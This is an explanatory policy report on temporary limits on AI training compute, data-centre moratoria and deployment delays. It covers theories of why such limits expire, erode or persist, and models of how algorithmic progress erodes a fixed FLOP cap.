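# What Happens to Temporary Limits on AI Compute and Deployment

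## What counts as a temporary limit on AI, and how such limits can end

A temporary limit on artificial intelligence is a restriction on building or releasing AI systems that comes with an end date, a review date or a stated condition for lifting it. Some companies impose such limits on themselves. In November 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Legislators have proposed other limits. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in 2026, would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes certain laws. Researchers have even drafted a treaty. Whether a temporary limit ends or comes up for review as promised depends a good deal on what exactly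 it restricts and what would end it.

### Training, compute and deployment

The AI models discussed here learn patterns from large amounts of data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides this process, called training, into two stages. In pre-training, a developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections, when the model makes mistakes. Pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Running the finished model to answer a user's question is called inference.

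Training and inference both need computing power, or compute. The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). According to the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sixteen H100s, a chip widely used for AI, need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. The largest known training run, according to the research institute Epoch AI, is that of the model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or fifty thousand times as much. The same sixteen chips would need more than nine centuries to complete it. Epoch AI (2026) also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable ones, has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

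Deployment means putting an AI system into use. A company can deploy a system internally, for its own staff and research, or externally, for customers. It can also publish a model's weights for anyone to download. This is hard to undo because, according to the draft treaty, nobody can feasibly stop people from using models whose weights are already public.

### What a limit can restrict

A compute cap is a ceiling on the total compute that anyone may use to train one model. The strict ceilings in the proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A cap needs many supporting measures. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes a regime in which inspectors monitor chips for forbidden training, track chip production so that new chips go only to monitored data centres, and restrict research that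 would make the cap easier to get around. Compute is also only a proxy for what a trained system can do, which is the real concern. The draft treaty states a preference for limiting training by those capabilities directly. But nobody knows for certain what a system can do until it exists, whereas a developer can estimate the FLOP of a run before starting it.

A moratorium, or temporary ban, can apply to building data centres, the large collections of networked computers on which companies train and run models. The Senate bill covers any site used for AI "at scale", as well as sites above 20 megawatts whose equipment has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Such a ban restricts future compute and leaves existing chips running. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. A ban on new projects alone would therefore take a while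 to affect the supply of compute, and the shortage would last for a while after the ban ended. The Senate bill would affect supply sooner because it also halts work already under way.

A deployment limit restricts the release of an existing model or the group of people who may use it. The developer may still be able to use the model internally, including for research on the next model, unless the limit covers that too. Anthropic's other measure of November 2026 is meant to address such internal use. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models.

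Limits could also apply to other quantities. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the research group AI Futures Project, suggests that a government could require companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to serving customers and to published safety research. The government could also bar companies from using models less than about nine months old for AI research, or cap the risk of human extinction or similar catastrophe that each company may create per month.

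### Why people propose temporary limits

Much of the case for temporary limits rests on uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities change quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench a useless rule, while one that waits for proof may leave the public exposed to those risks. A provisional rule is one response, since it lets a government act now and correct the rule later.

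But the same uncertainty makes it hard to choose the end date. Gan (2026) gives an example in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of slowing AI. In its scenario, safety research must halve the danger of the final model about 5.8 times to bring it under a ceiling. If a company devotes all its compute to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the whole job takes at least 17 months. The company has 30 months before a foreign rival might catch up. If safety research turned out to be half as productive, the job would take about 34 months and the company would miss the deadline. These inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, since nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in such units. Even so, the example shows how much the right length of a pause depends on that productivity, which rule-makers don't know.

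Lost benefits are another reason. Compute spent on safety research, or left idle, does not serve customers. In Gan's scenario, one cautious policy cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have received in the first two years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and anyone who expects that would see an indefinite ban as a very large loss. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues instead for slowing down enough to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work.

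An end date also makes agreement easier. Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, a commentary on AI legislation, points out that lawmakers and the public may accept a bold measure more readily if they can see when it stops. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects the same between governments: states will prefer agreements with a plausible way out, because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. But Frazier warns that legislators may win over opponents by promising a faithful review, and the temporary law may still become permanent because political conditions change or the review omits something important.

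People who favour a temporary slowdown disagree widely about its length. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants a slower pace. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants an immediate pause on AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown, and believes that getting the risk very low will take many years. The main question is how soon anyone could learn to build superhuman AI safely. A short limit can achieve its purpose if that takes a year or two of work, but otherwise it will expire with the problem unsolved.

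### How a limit can be temporary

The simplest way to end a temporary limit is to set a fixed date. A sunset clause, for example, ends a law on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Finke rates a fixed time limit high on verifiability, because everyone can tell when the date has come, but low on accuracy, because the date doesn't show whether the danger has passed. Developers who expect the limit to lapse can also use the time to prepare for a burst of training. Some dates set only a minimum length. The March 2023 open letter quoted in the Senate bill asked laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for "at least 6 months", and Anthropic's delay runs until "at least" January.

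Some limits end only when a condition is met. Under the Senate bill, the moratorium would end only after Congress passes laws that ensure, among other things, that the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, that workers share in the gains, and that new data centres do not raise consumers' electricity bills. Those laws must also expressly end the moratorium, so it would continue if Congress met every other requirement but left out that provision. If nobody acts, the moratorium would therefore continue, whereas a limit with a sunset clause would expire.

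A law or agreement with a review date sets a time when somebody must decide what happens to the limit. Finke recommends a version of this for an international compute cap. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Frazier lists what drafters of any such clause must settle, including the review criteria, the share of votes needed for renewal, and whether renewal starts another trial period or makes the law permanent.

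The loosest form is only a promise that the measure is provisional. Anthropic calls its 14-day wait experimental, which suggests that the company may change it but does not commit anyone to a date. Calling a limit "temporary" does not guarantee that it will end either. The Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez describes the bill as a "temporary prohibition" in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), but the prohibition would last until Congress passes comprehensive legislation, which it might never do.

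### Five outcomes

What becomes of a temporary limit falls under five headings.

- Expiry: the limit ends, on its date or because its condition for lifting was met.
- Erosion: the limit stays in force on paper but restrains less and less. For a compute cap the usual cause is algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that let developers reach the same capability with less compute. The draft treaty anticipates this and provides for adjusting its thresholds.
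- Ratchet: the limit, or the powers and offices created to run it, outlasts the reason for it.
- Incumbent protection: the limit survives because established firms gain from it. Finke raises a broader version of this worry, that some actor may spend resources on keeping an agreement in place after safe development has become possible.
- Reviewed renewal: somebody extends, changes or ends the limit after examining evidence that could have gone either way.

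These outcomes can combine. If the Senate bill's moratorium ended as drafted, the construction ban would expire and a federal system for approving AI products, with no end date, would take its place. The bill's supporters want that result, and it would count as a ratchet only if the approval system outlived the dangers that justified it. A renewal after review can also extend a limit that has already begun to erode.

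### Four questions for any case

Four questions help sort out such mixtures: Was the limit still in force after its end date? Did it still restrain anyone? Who reviewed it, and on what evidence? What remained afterwards? A hypothetical case shows how the answers can differ from one another.

Suppose a country bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP for two years, from January 2027 to December 2028. The law creates an office that registers every run above 10^25 FLOP and must report on the cap after eighteen months. When the law passes, the worrying capability takes about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to reach. In December 2028 the legislature does nothing and the ban lapses. On the first question, whether the limit was in force after its end date, this is a clean expiry, and a newspaper would report that the cap had ended on time.

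The answer to the second question is less clear-cut. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, then after about eighteen months a developer could reach the worrying capability with a run just under the cap. The cap would have eroded, because for its last six months it would no longer hold back the capability it was written to hold back, though it may still have stopped companies from building something stronger. A limit can also be weak from its first day, without any erosion. Lifland's modelling puts Anthropic's training delay at six weeks and suggests that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime.

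Suppose the office reported on schedule, but took all its evidence from three companies that had trained very large models before the cap began, and the legislature never debated the report. This would be neither a reviewed renewal nor a reviewed ending, because nothing in the report could have changed the result. The same lapse in December 2028 would deserve more trust if the office had commissioned independent tests and stated what result would lead it to recommend an extension.

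Only the office remains, because its section of the law had no end date. In 2030 it is still registering runs and charging fees. The register may be worth keeping if the danger persists, but if the danger has passed, the office is a ratchet. Suppose the three companies also lobbied to keep the fees, which they can easily afford and a new firm cannot. That would suggest incumbent protection, but evidence that the companies gained from the fees would not be enough to establish it. There would also have to be evidence that their support helped keep the fees in place.

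If the legislature instead lifts the cap after ten months, the cap has not necessarily failed. Finke distinguishes between leaving an agreement because it has achieved its purpose and wanting to leave although it has not. If independent tests show in month ten that developers can control the worrying kind of model, keeping the cap for another fourteen months only delays the benefits. If the legislature lifts the cap that same month because a foreign company has trained a larger model, the cap has not achieved its purpose. The date alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

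We can tell them apart only if somebody wrote down the limit's purpose beforehand, precisely enough to check. Even then, Finke notes that companies with money at stake will try to meet the wording of a condition regardless of its intent, and that an opponent of relaxation could even stage AI incidents. A government can also lift a limit gradually, for example by raising a compute cap in steps, as Finke envisages. Each step then needs its own evidence that the previous one did no harm.

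## Theories of why temporary rules lapse or last

In *Temporary Legislation*, a study of expiring laws in the United States, Gersen (2007) points out that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in the default, which is what happens if nobody acts. Legislators can still repeal a permanent law or extend a temporary one. Lawyers, economists and historians disagree about how much the default matters and who gains from it, and their theories make different predictions about a temporary limit on AI.

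### A second decision with better information

Passing a law takes votes, time and bargaining, and whoever wants to change the default has to do that work. Opponents of a permanent compute cap must assemble a majority to repeal it, while opponents of an expiring cap only have to block its renewal. An end date also forces the subject onto the agenda. Gersen reports that in 1992 expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 percent of committee chairs in Congress.

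Gersen separates the effort of passing a law from the effort of defending it afterwards. A short-term law is usually easier to pass, and it is easy to defend because its opponents would rather wait than fight for early repeal. When it expires, its supporters must repeat the effort of passing it. The total effort can be higher or lower than for a permanent law, but much of it moves to the year of expiry. With a ten-year term, interest groups should behave at first as if the law were permanent.

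The main benefit of expiry is that legislators get to decide again. By the end date, they know at least as much about the problem as they did at the start, and public fear of a new and vivid risk may have faded. Because lobbyists must come back, legislators can also punish those who misled them. *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, a thesis in law and economics, models this last effect and finds that expiry can induce lobbies to reveal information useful for later extensions. If Gersen is right, whether a temporary limit on AI ends or continues should depend on what people have learned about the danger.

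Gersen cautions that legislators may ignore the new information, as Congress did when it extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that the credit had little or no effect on hiring. Gersen also notes that companies may behave differently under a rule they expect to end. A developer that expects a two-year compute cap to lapse might wait instead of learning to work within it, and the two years would reveal little about the cost of a permanent cap. Gersen therefore expects temporary laws to be more informative when the information comes from outside, for example from scientific research that continues in the meantime. A pause that gives safety researchers time fits this description better than a trial of how companies cope with a cap.

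Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, doubts that making legislators decide again when a law expires does much good. Legislators are unlikely to know the right scope or length for an expiring law, and nobody outside Congress can make them use the review well. Kysar also argues that expiry dates let legislators draw more money and favours from interest groups, and that they disrupt everyone's planning. Kysar recommends a presumption in favour of laws without end dates, but a weaker one for emergencies and experiments. A cap on AI would probably count as an emergency measure or an experiment, so the two scholars disagree less about such a cap than about expiring tax cuts.

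### The ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs is less hopeful about what remains after an emergency. In *Crisis, bigger government, and ideological change* (1985) and the book *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he describes a ratchet in the growth of American government. Government grows steadily in normal times, expands suddenly in a crisis, and shrinks afterward, but not all the way back.

The ratchet should be measured against the path government would have followed without the crisis. Suppose an agency has 100 inspectors and grows by 3 percent a year, so that after four years it would have about 113. If a crisis instead raises the number to 300 and it falls to 150 by the end of those four years, the ratchet is the extra 37 inspectors, provided that the gap doesn't soon close. Higgs cares more about government's scope, meaning the kinds of decisions it controls, than about its size.

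Higgs argues that government expands in a crisis partly because people want it to act and direct controls hide more of their cost than taxes do. A compute cap hides its cost in this way, because the treasury spends little and customers never see the services they lose. He attributes the incomplete retreat after the crisis to a change in beliefs. Officials become better at running the controls, some people build careers on them, and the public notices that the worst predictions about them did not come true. Many people come to accept what they first saw as a necessary evil.

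For AI, the theory predicts that a temporary limit would leave behind a legal precedent and institutions like the registration office in the earlier example, which remained after the cap ended. The next alarmed government would build on these, much as President Franklin Roosevelt used a First World War law to close the banks in 1933.

The statistical support for the ratchet is weaker than it looks. Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, examined U.S. federal spending since 1800 and found apparent ratchets after the Civil War, both world wars and the Great Depression. After accounting for war-related spending and for how closely each year's spending tends to follow the last, Holcombe could clearly identify ratchets only for the First World War and the Depression. Higgs replies, in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the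 Ratchet Effect*, that the most important legacies are institutions and ideas, which spending figures cannot measure. That is a fair point, but it makes the theory harder to refute unless someone specifies in advance which powers or beliefs should survive.

Governments also scale back programmes. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) introduces research that uses ideology to explain why the United States began to reduce its nuclear arsenal in the mid-1960s. If changes in belief can either shrink or preserve a government programme, we cannot predict from a crisis alone which will happen.

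### Small groups and sunk investments

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with much to gain organises more easily than a large group whose members each lose a little. This can help rules last. Suppose a limit on AI earns three companies $200 million a year each and costs 100 million users $10 a year each. The users lose $1 billion and the companies gain $600 million. Each company still has good reason to hire lobbyists, but no user would spend more than $10 on the matter, and every user would benefit from a campaign that others paid for. The limit could therefore survive even though it does more harm than good.

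Olson's argument can also predict that a limit will lapse. A strict compute cap restrains the few companies able to train the largest models, while its benefit, a lower risk of disaster, is spread over everybody. The companies are then the organised group, and they favour ending the cap. They would favour keeping it if it also kept out new competitors and they valued that protection more than the freedom to train larger models.

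Coate and Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, object to the usual interest-group explanation for why rules last. A group strong enough to defend a rule should have been strong enough to obtain it in the first place, so the group's strength doesn't show that adopting the rule made it last. Coate and Morris argue instead that adopting a rule changes investment, which helps the rule last.

To illustrate their model, suppose a firm earns 10 a year in its present business. A government policy would raise the profit in another business from 6 to 13, and switching businesses in either direction costs 2. Before the policy exists, the firm would pay at most 1 to get it, because switching would leave it with 11 instead of 10. After the firm has switched, it would pay up to 5 to keep the policy, because it earns 13 if the policy continues but only 8 if the policy ends and it has to switch back.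 If winning over a lawmaker costs 3, the firm will not lobby to introduce the policy but will lobby to keep it. A company that builds specially monitored data centres to comply with an AI limit could come to support the limit for the same reason.

Coate and Morris assume that citizens do not organise against the firm, and acknowledge that their result depends on this. *Policy Persistence and Rent Extraction* (2013) describes another way protection can outlast its purpose. Politicians may first support a project for its real benefits, then keep supporting it when only the lobby still gains. An AI limit could persist in the same way even if it was proposed in good faith.

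### Not knowing who will win

Voters can also keep a bad rule because they don't know how they would fare without it. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, show this with an example in which voters are rational and not averse to risk. Of 100 voters, 40 know that they would each gain 0.2 from a reform. Of the other 60, 20 would gain 0.2 and 40 would lose 0.2, but nobody knows who belongs to which group. Each of these 60 voters therefore expects to lose about 0.067, so they all vote against the reform and defeat it, although 60 of the 100 voters would have gained.

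Voters can also make the opposite mistake and pass a reform that hurts most of them. Suppose 10 voters are sure to gain 0.3, and the other 90 know that 20 of them will gain 0.3 and 70 will lose 0.067, but not who. Each of the 90 expects to gain about 0.015, so the reform passes. Once the 70 discover that they have lost, they can repeal it at the next vote. When voters reject a reform, however, they don't learn who would have gained from it, so they keep rejecting it. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that uncertainty favours whatever is already in place.

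By this reasoning, a temporary AI limit could either lapse or last. A trial lets people discover whether they gain from the limit, and if it hurts most of them, they should vote it down. But once the limit has become normal, people may not know who would gain from lifting it. A small developer that can't tell whether it would prosper or fail in unrestricted competition may prefer to keep the limit.

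A short trial can also be harder to adopt than a permanent rule. In the model, people must invest to adapt, and some who would support a permanent reform reject a temporary one because they would not recover their investment. This is compatible with Frazier's point that an end date makes a bold measure easier to accept, because the date reassures people who only bear the limit and don't have to invest to benefit from it.

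Ciccone (2001), in *Resistance to Reform*, disputes that uncertainty generally biases voters against reform. If every voter has the same chance of winning, each voter's expected gain equals the average gain, so uncertainty blocks only policies that reduce total income. Uncertainty can also help a reform pass when most voters will lose a little but each hopes to be among the few who gain a lot. Once the reform is in place, some people move into the activities it favours and vote to keep it. Ciccone's argument, like Coate and Morris's, therefore implies that a rule should last longer when more people have rearranged their affairs around it.

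### Lawmakers who want lobbyists to return

Expiry dates may benefit the lawmakers who write them. If a valuable rule lapses every three years, the companies that benefit from it must return to lawmakers every three years with donations or other support. Economists call this practice rent extraction, and Gersen cites Fred McChesney's book *Money for Nothing* (1997) for the general theory. The theory predicts that lawmakers will renew the rule repeatedly for short periods, decide each renewal close to the deadline, and have little interest in settling the question permanently.

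Some arithmetic weakens the argument. Suppose a rule is worth $1 million a year to a company that values each year's benefit at nine-tenths of the previous year's. A permanent rule is then worth $10 million today, and a three-year rule is worth $2.71 million. If the company pays full value for each three-year term forever, those payments are also worth $10 million today, so lawmakers as a group gain nothing by dividing the rule into short terms. Gersen makes the same point more generally, arguing that interest groups will pay less for a rule that may not last, so neither side should always prefer short terms.

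The sums no longer match if the firm invests between adoption and renewal. In the earlier example of the firm that switched businesses, the policy was worth 1 to it before the switch and 5 afterwards, so a lawmaker could ask for much more at renewal than at adoption. A firm that foresaw this might refuse to invest. Short-term deals also matter when legislators do not expect to stay long. Gersen reports that short-term tax deals became more frequent as turnover rose on the committees that write tax law.

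### Pressure from rivals

A limit that several countries or companies observe may also fail because each gains by leaving first. Suppose two countries each gain 3 units of benefit a year while both keep a limit. If one leaves alone, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. If both leave, each gets 1. Each country gains more by leaving, whatever the other does, so both leave and get 1 instead of 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

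The limit can last if the countries choose each year whether to stay. If one country leaves and the other responds by leaving for good a year later, the first gets 4 once and 1 every year after that, instead of 3 every year. Staying is then worthwhile for a country that gives next year's gains at least a third of the weight of this year's. Slower detection makes the limit harder to sustain, because the required weight rises to about 0.58 if the departure goes unnoticed for two years.

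A fixed end date gives two countries a reason to abandon a shared limit early. In the final year, neither has future cooperation to lose, so both leave. Because both can foresee this, they also have no reason to stay in the year before, and so on back to the beginning. By this argument, an international limit with a known last day will be fragile, while one with an uncertain end may hold.

All of this depends on the payoffs. If a country that trains a dangerous model alone also endangers itself, leaving might bring it a payoff of 2 instead of 4. It would then prefer to stay as long as it trusted the other country to stay. People who disagree about whether rivals can hold to an AI limit are therefore partly disagreeing about how dangerous the forbidden systems are.

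Competition can also strengthen the ratchet. Hall and Yonk describe a study of relations between the United States and China since the 1970s in which each government's expansion serves as a crisis for the other, making it harder for either to scale back. Rivalry could therefore end a limit on AI companies while preserving the government powers that came with it.

### A worked bargain

A small bargaining example shows how the default and lawmakers' preferences interact. In this example, a cap's strictness runs from 0 (no cap) to 10. The cap is currently 6, and two lawmakers must both agree to change it. The lenient lawmaker prefers 2, the strict one prefers 7, and each likes a cap less the further it is from their preferred value.

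If the cap is permanent, it stays at 6 because the lenient lawmaker would block any increase, the strict one would block any reduction, and nobody has to agree to keep it.

Now suppose the cap expires to 0, meaning no cap. The lenient lawmaker's ideal is a cap of 2, so a cap of 4 is as bad as none, and 4 is the most this lawmaker will accept. The strict lawmaker prefers any cap to none. The cap is renewed at 2 if the lenient lawmaker makes the only offer, and at 4 if the strict one does. If they fail to agree, the cap lapses, even though both would have preferred a cap of 2 to none.

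The law could also say that the cap falls to 3 on the end date. It would then stay at 3, because the lenient lawmaker would refuse anything higher and the strict one would refuse anything lower. A default between the two lawmakers' ideals removes the risk of an accidental lapse, but it also means the end date no longer prompts a new bargain.

The table keeps the original example and changes one thing at a time. The ranges hold if the lawmakers reach a deal whenever one would benefit both.

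| What changes | Permanent cap | Cap that expires to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The lenient lawmaker now wants no cap | 6 | 0: expiry |
| New evidence of safety moves the strict lawmaker from 7 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3: reviewed renewal |
| Familiarity moves the lenient lawmaker from 2 to 5 | 6 | 5 to 7: ratchet |
| A protected company rewards the lenient lawmaker for renewal | 6 | 2 to 6: incumbent protection |
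| Better training methods cut the cap's real strictness to 3 | 3: erosion | 2 to 4 |

When new evidence brings lawmakers close to agreement, it hardly matters whether a cap expires by default, since they will remove even a permanent one. An end date also does not protect against the ratchet that Higgs describes, because it works only if somebody still wants the rule to end. A lawmaker who has grown used to the cap may renew it at a stricter level.

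In the fourth row, the company's support is worth 2 points of strictness to the lenient lawmaker, who will therefore accept a cap of up to 6 instead of 4. If the cap were permanent, the company would not need to offer this support, because the strict lawmaker's veto would already protect it. Rent extraction relies on the company having this need when the cap is temporary.

Contrary to the usual expectation, an end date can help keep a cap strict when better methods erode it. Once the real strictness of a permanent cap has fallen to 3, the lenient lawmaker will refuse to tighten it until its strictness falls below 2. If the cap expires, the strict lawmaker has a chance to restore it to 4.

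### Telling the theories apart

The best evidence would come from comparing similar limits that differ in whether they expire or continue by default. The bargaining example implies that the default makes a large difference where lawmakers disagree and almost no difference where they agree. But legislators do not assign end dates at random. If they attach them mostly to contested laws, simply counting how many laws survive will mix up the effect of the end date with the effect of the controversy.

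The hardest test of Gersen's theory is a case where the evidence supports one outcome and organised interests want the other. Suppose independent tests show that a limit is no longer needed, but the largest companies want to keep it. Ending the limit would support Gersen's theory, while renewing it would favour Olson's or Coate and Morris's.

Lobbying records could help distinguish these explanations. If Olson is right, the same companies should lobby for the limit at adoption and at renewal. Coate and Morris would expect new defenders at renewal, who lobby harder the more they have spent on adapting to the limit. Fernandez and Rodrik would expect some people to change sides because they have learned that they gain from it, even if they have invested nothing. They report that businesses in South Korea, Chile and Turkey opposed trade reform and later became its firmest defenders. This fits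 their theory, but it also fits Coate and Morris's, since many of those businesses had presumably invested in exporting by then.

A rise in donations before each deadline would be consistent with rent extraction, but lobbyists who return with honest information may also bring donations. If a legislature kept choosing short renewals when the extra time could not help resolve any open question, that would be stronger evidence of rent extraction.

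To test the ratchet theory, a researcher has to compare the staff and powers that remain after the cap ends with the trend before the crisis, and check whether officials use them again in the next crisis. Competitive pressure is a better explanation than the findings of governments' own reviews if governments abandon a limit soon after a rival trains a larger model, or shortly before a known end date, regardless of what those reviews found.

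## Models of how a fixed compute cap loses its effect

Even if lawmakers and rival countries keep a compute cap and everybody obeys it, the cap can gradually lose its effect, as in the earlier example of a two-year ban. How soon this happens depends on how far the cap is below the compute that dangerous systems need and on how fast methods improve. Researchers don't know either number well.

### The proposed caps

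*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, four of which set a strict ceiling for a training run. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets the lowest, at 10^24 FLOP. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley wrote it, and they want a halt that could last decades. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets the ceiling at 10^25. *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre) both set it at 10^27 and would require a licence above 10^25.

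A cap of 10^24 FLOP would prohibit anyone from repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took roughly four and five times that much compute. A cap of 10^27 FLOP is about twice what Grok 4 needed, so it would not have stopped any known training run. MIRI's researchers chose a low figure because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they think setting the cap too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it too low.

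### How long a fixed cap lasts

Suppose a worrying capability takes R times as much compute as the cap allows, and better methods divide the compute it needs by *a* every year. After *t* years, the capability needs R/*a*^*t* times the cap. The cap stops preventing it when that ratio falls to 1, which happens after

*t* = ln R / ln *a* years.

Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* cites estimates of *a* from 3 to 60. If the capability needs 100 times the cap, the cap prevents it for 4.2 years when *a* is 3 and 1.1 years when *a* is 60.

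Because the formula uses logarithms, a much stricter cap adds only a few years. Lowering the cap from 10^27 to 10^24 makes R a thousand times larger, which adds 6.3 years if methods improve threefold a year, three years if they improve tenfold, and 1.7 years if they improve sixtyfold. Uncertainty about R matters less for the same reason. If the capability turned out to need 200 times the cap instead of 100, the cap would last another seven or eight months at the threefold rate and two months at the sixtyfold rate.

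### How fast methods improve

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of language model pre-training between 2012 and 2023. The sixtyfold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher. For each of several capability levels, Scher took the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached the level with the least compute so far, and fitted a line to them to estimate how fast the requirement fell. Sixtyfold is an average of the lines' rates, using weights Scher chose. The median line gives 16-fold. Scher forecast about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200, so the top of Barnett's range is well above Scher's 20-fold forecast.

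Other direct comparisons are just as noisy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a median near tenfold and a range from 2 to 400, and describes the method as quite unreliable. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho illustrates the problem with GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that pace continued for twelve months, methods would improve 244 million-fold.

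Statistical models avoid such absurd results but rely on strong assumptions. One of Ho's models falsely assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than that model implies. Given all this, Ho's best guess is tenfold growth a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

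At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds an improvement of about 1.6-fold a year when the amount of data and model size stay fixed. Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Ho suspects that most recent gains came from better training data, which a comparison at fixed data may largely leave out. A developer under a cap can still use better data, so the measure that includes those gains is the relevant one here.

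| Estimate | Yearly improvement | Years until the cap fails, if R = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, data and model size fixed | 1.6-fold | 9.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 study | 3-fold | 4.2 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 2.0 |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 1.7 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 1.1 |

The higher estimates probably overstate how fast a cap would erode, because they reflect a world in which somebody is always training larger models. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities for 3 percent of its training compute. The usual estimates include only the small model's compute, which makes distillation look like a large improvement in method. If everyone obeyed a cap, developers could still distil existing models, but they would have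 no new, larger ones to distil.

### Whether a cap would slow the improvement

Distillation is one reason to think that a cap would slow the progress that erodes it. Another is that some innovations yield large gains only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72 percent of the paper's estimated efficiency gains at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. If that is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from new ideas came from using a few old ideas at increasing scale, and a cap would end that source of gains.

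The experiments behind this result used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to 10^23. A University of Chicago team provides some support. It reviewed the literature and ran small tests for Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, and found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. But a cap of 10^25 or 10^27 leaves room for very large experiments, and Ho notes that capabilities rose during 2025 without much growth in training compute.

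AI systems that do AI research could, however, weaken a cap's effect. A cap on training still lets companies run as many copies of existing models as their chips allow, and those copies can look for better methods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines whether this research could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed human staff. For that to happen, AI must take over a growing share of research tasks fast enough, and each chip's research output on the tasks AI already does must also grow fast enough. The central estimate comfortably meets the first condition but only narrowly meets the second, because each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Progress could slow down if that figure were below 2.

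Both conditions hold in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability. The model also leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, which is what a cap would restrict. The model does show that progress need not slow merely because chips and staff are fixed.

If methods would improve tenfold a year without a cap, and the cap doesn't change that rate, the erosion formula implies that a cap with R = 100 lasts two years. If the cap halves the growth rate, the yearly factor drops to the square root of 10, about 3.2, and the cap lasts four years. If AI research accelerates instead, the cap lasts less than two years. Nobody has observed a binding cap on frontier training, so the evidence for choosing between these cases is indirect.

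### Compute at run time and training across many sites

Developers can also improve a finished model's performance by giving it more compute when it runs. Reasoning models, for example, work through a problem at length before they answer. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models gained about as much on some science and mathematics tests as a tenfold increase in training compute would have produced. A gain of that size cuts R from 100 to 10 and halves the life of the cap, from 4.2 years to 2.1 if methods improve threefold a year. Some of the estimates above already include part of this gain, so adding the full gain to them would count that part twice.

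A cap on training does not cover the compute used to run a model. *The Closing Window* notes that this problem is easier to manage if a model becomes dangerous only when it runs on a great many chips, because the operator will then need a large data centre, which inspectors may already be watching. Otherwise it is much harder, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

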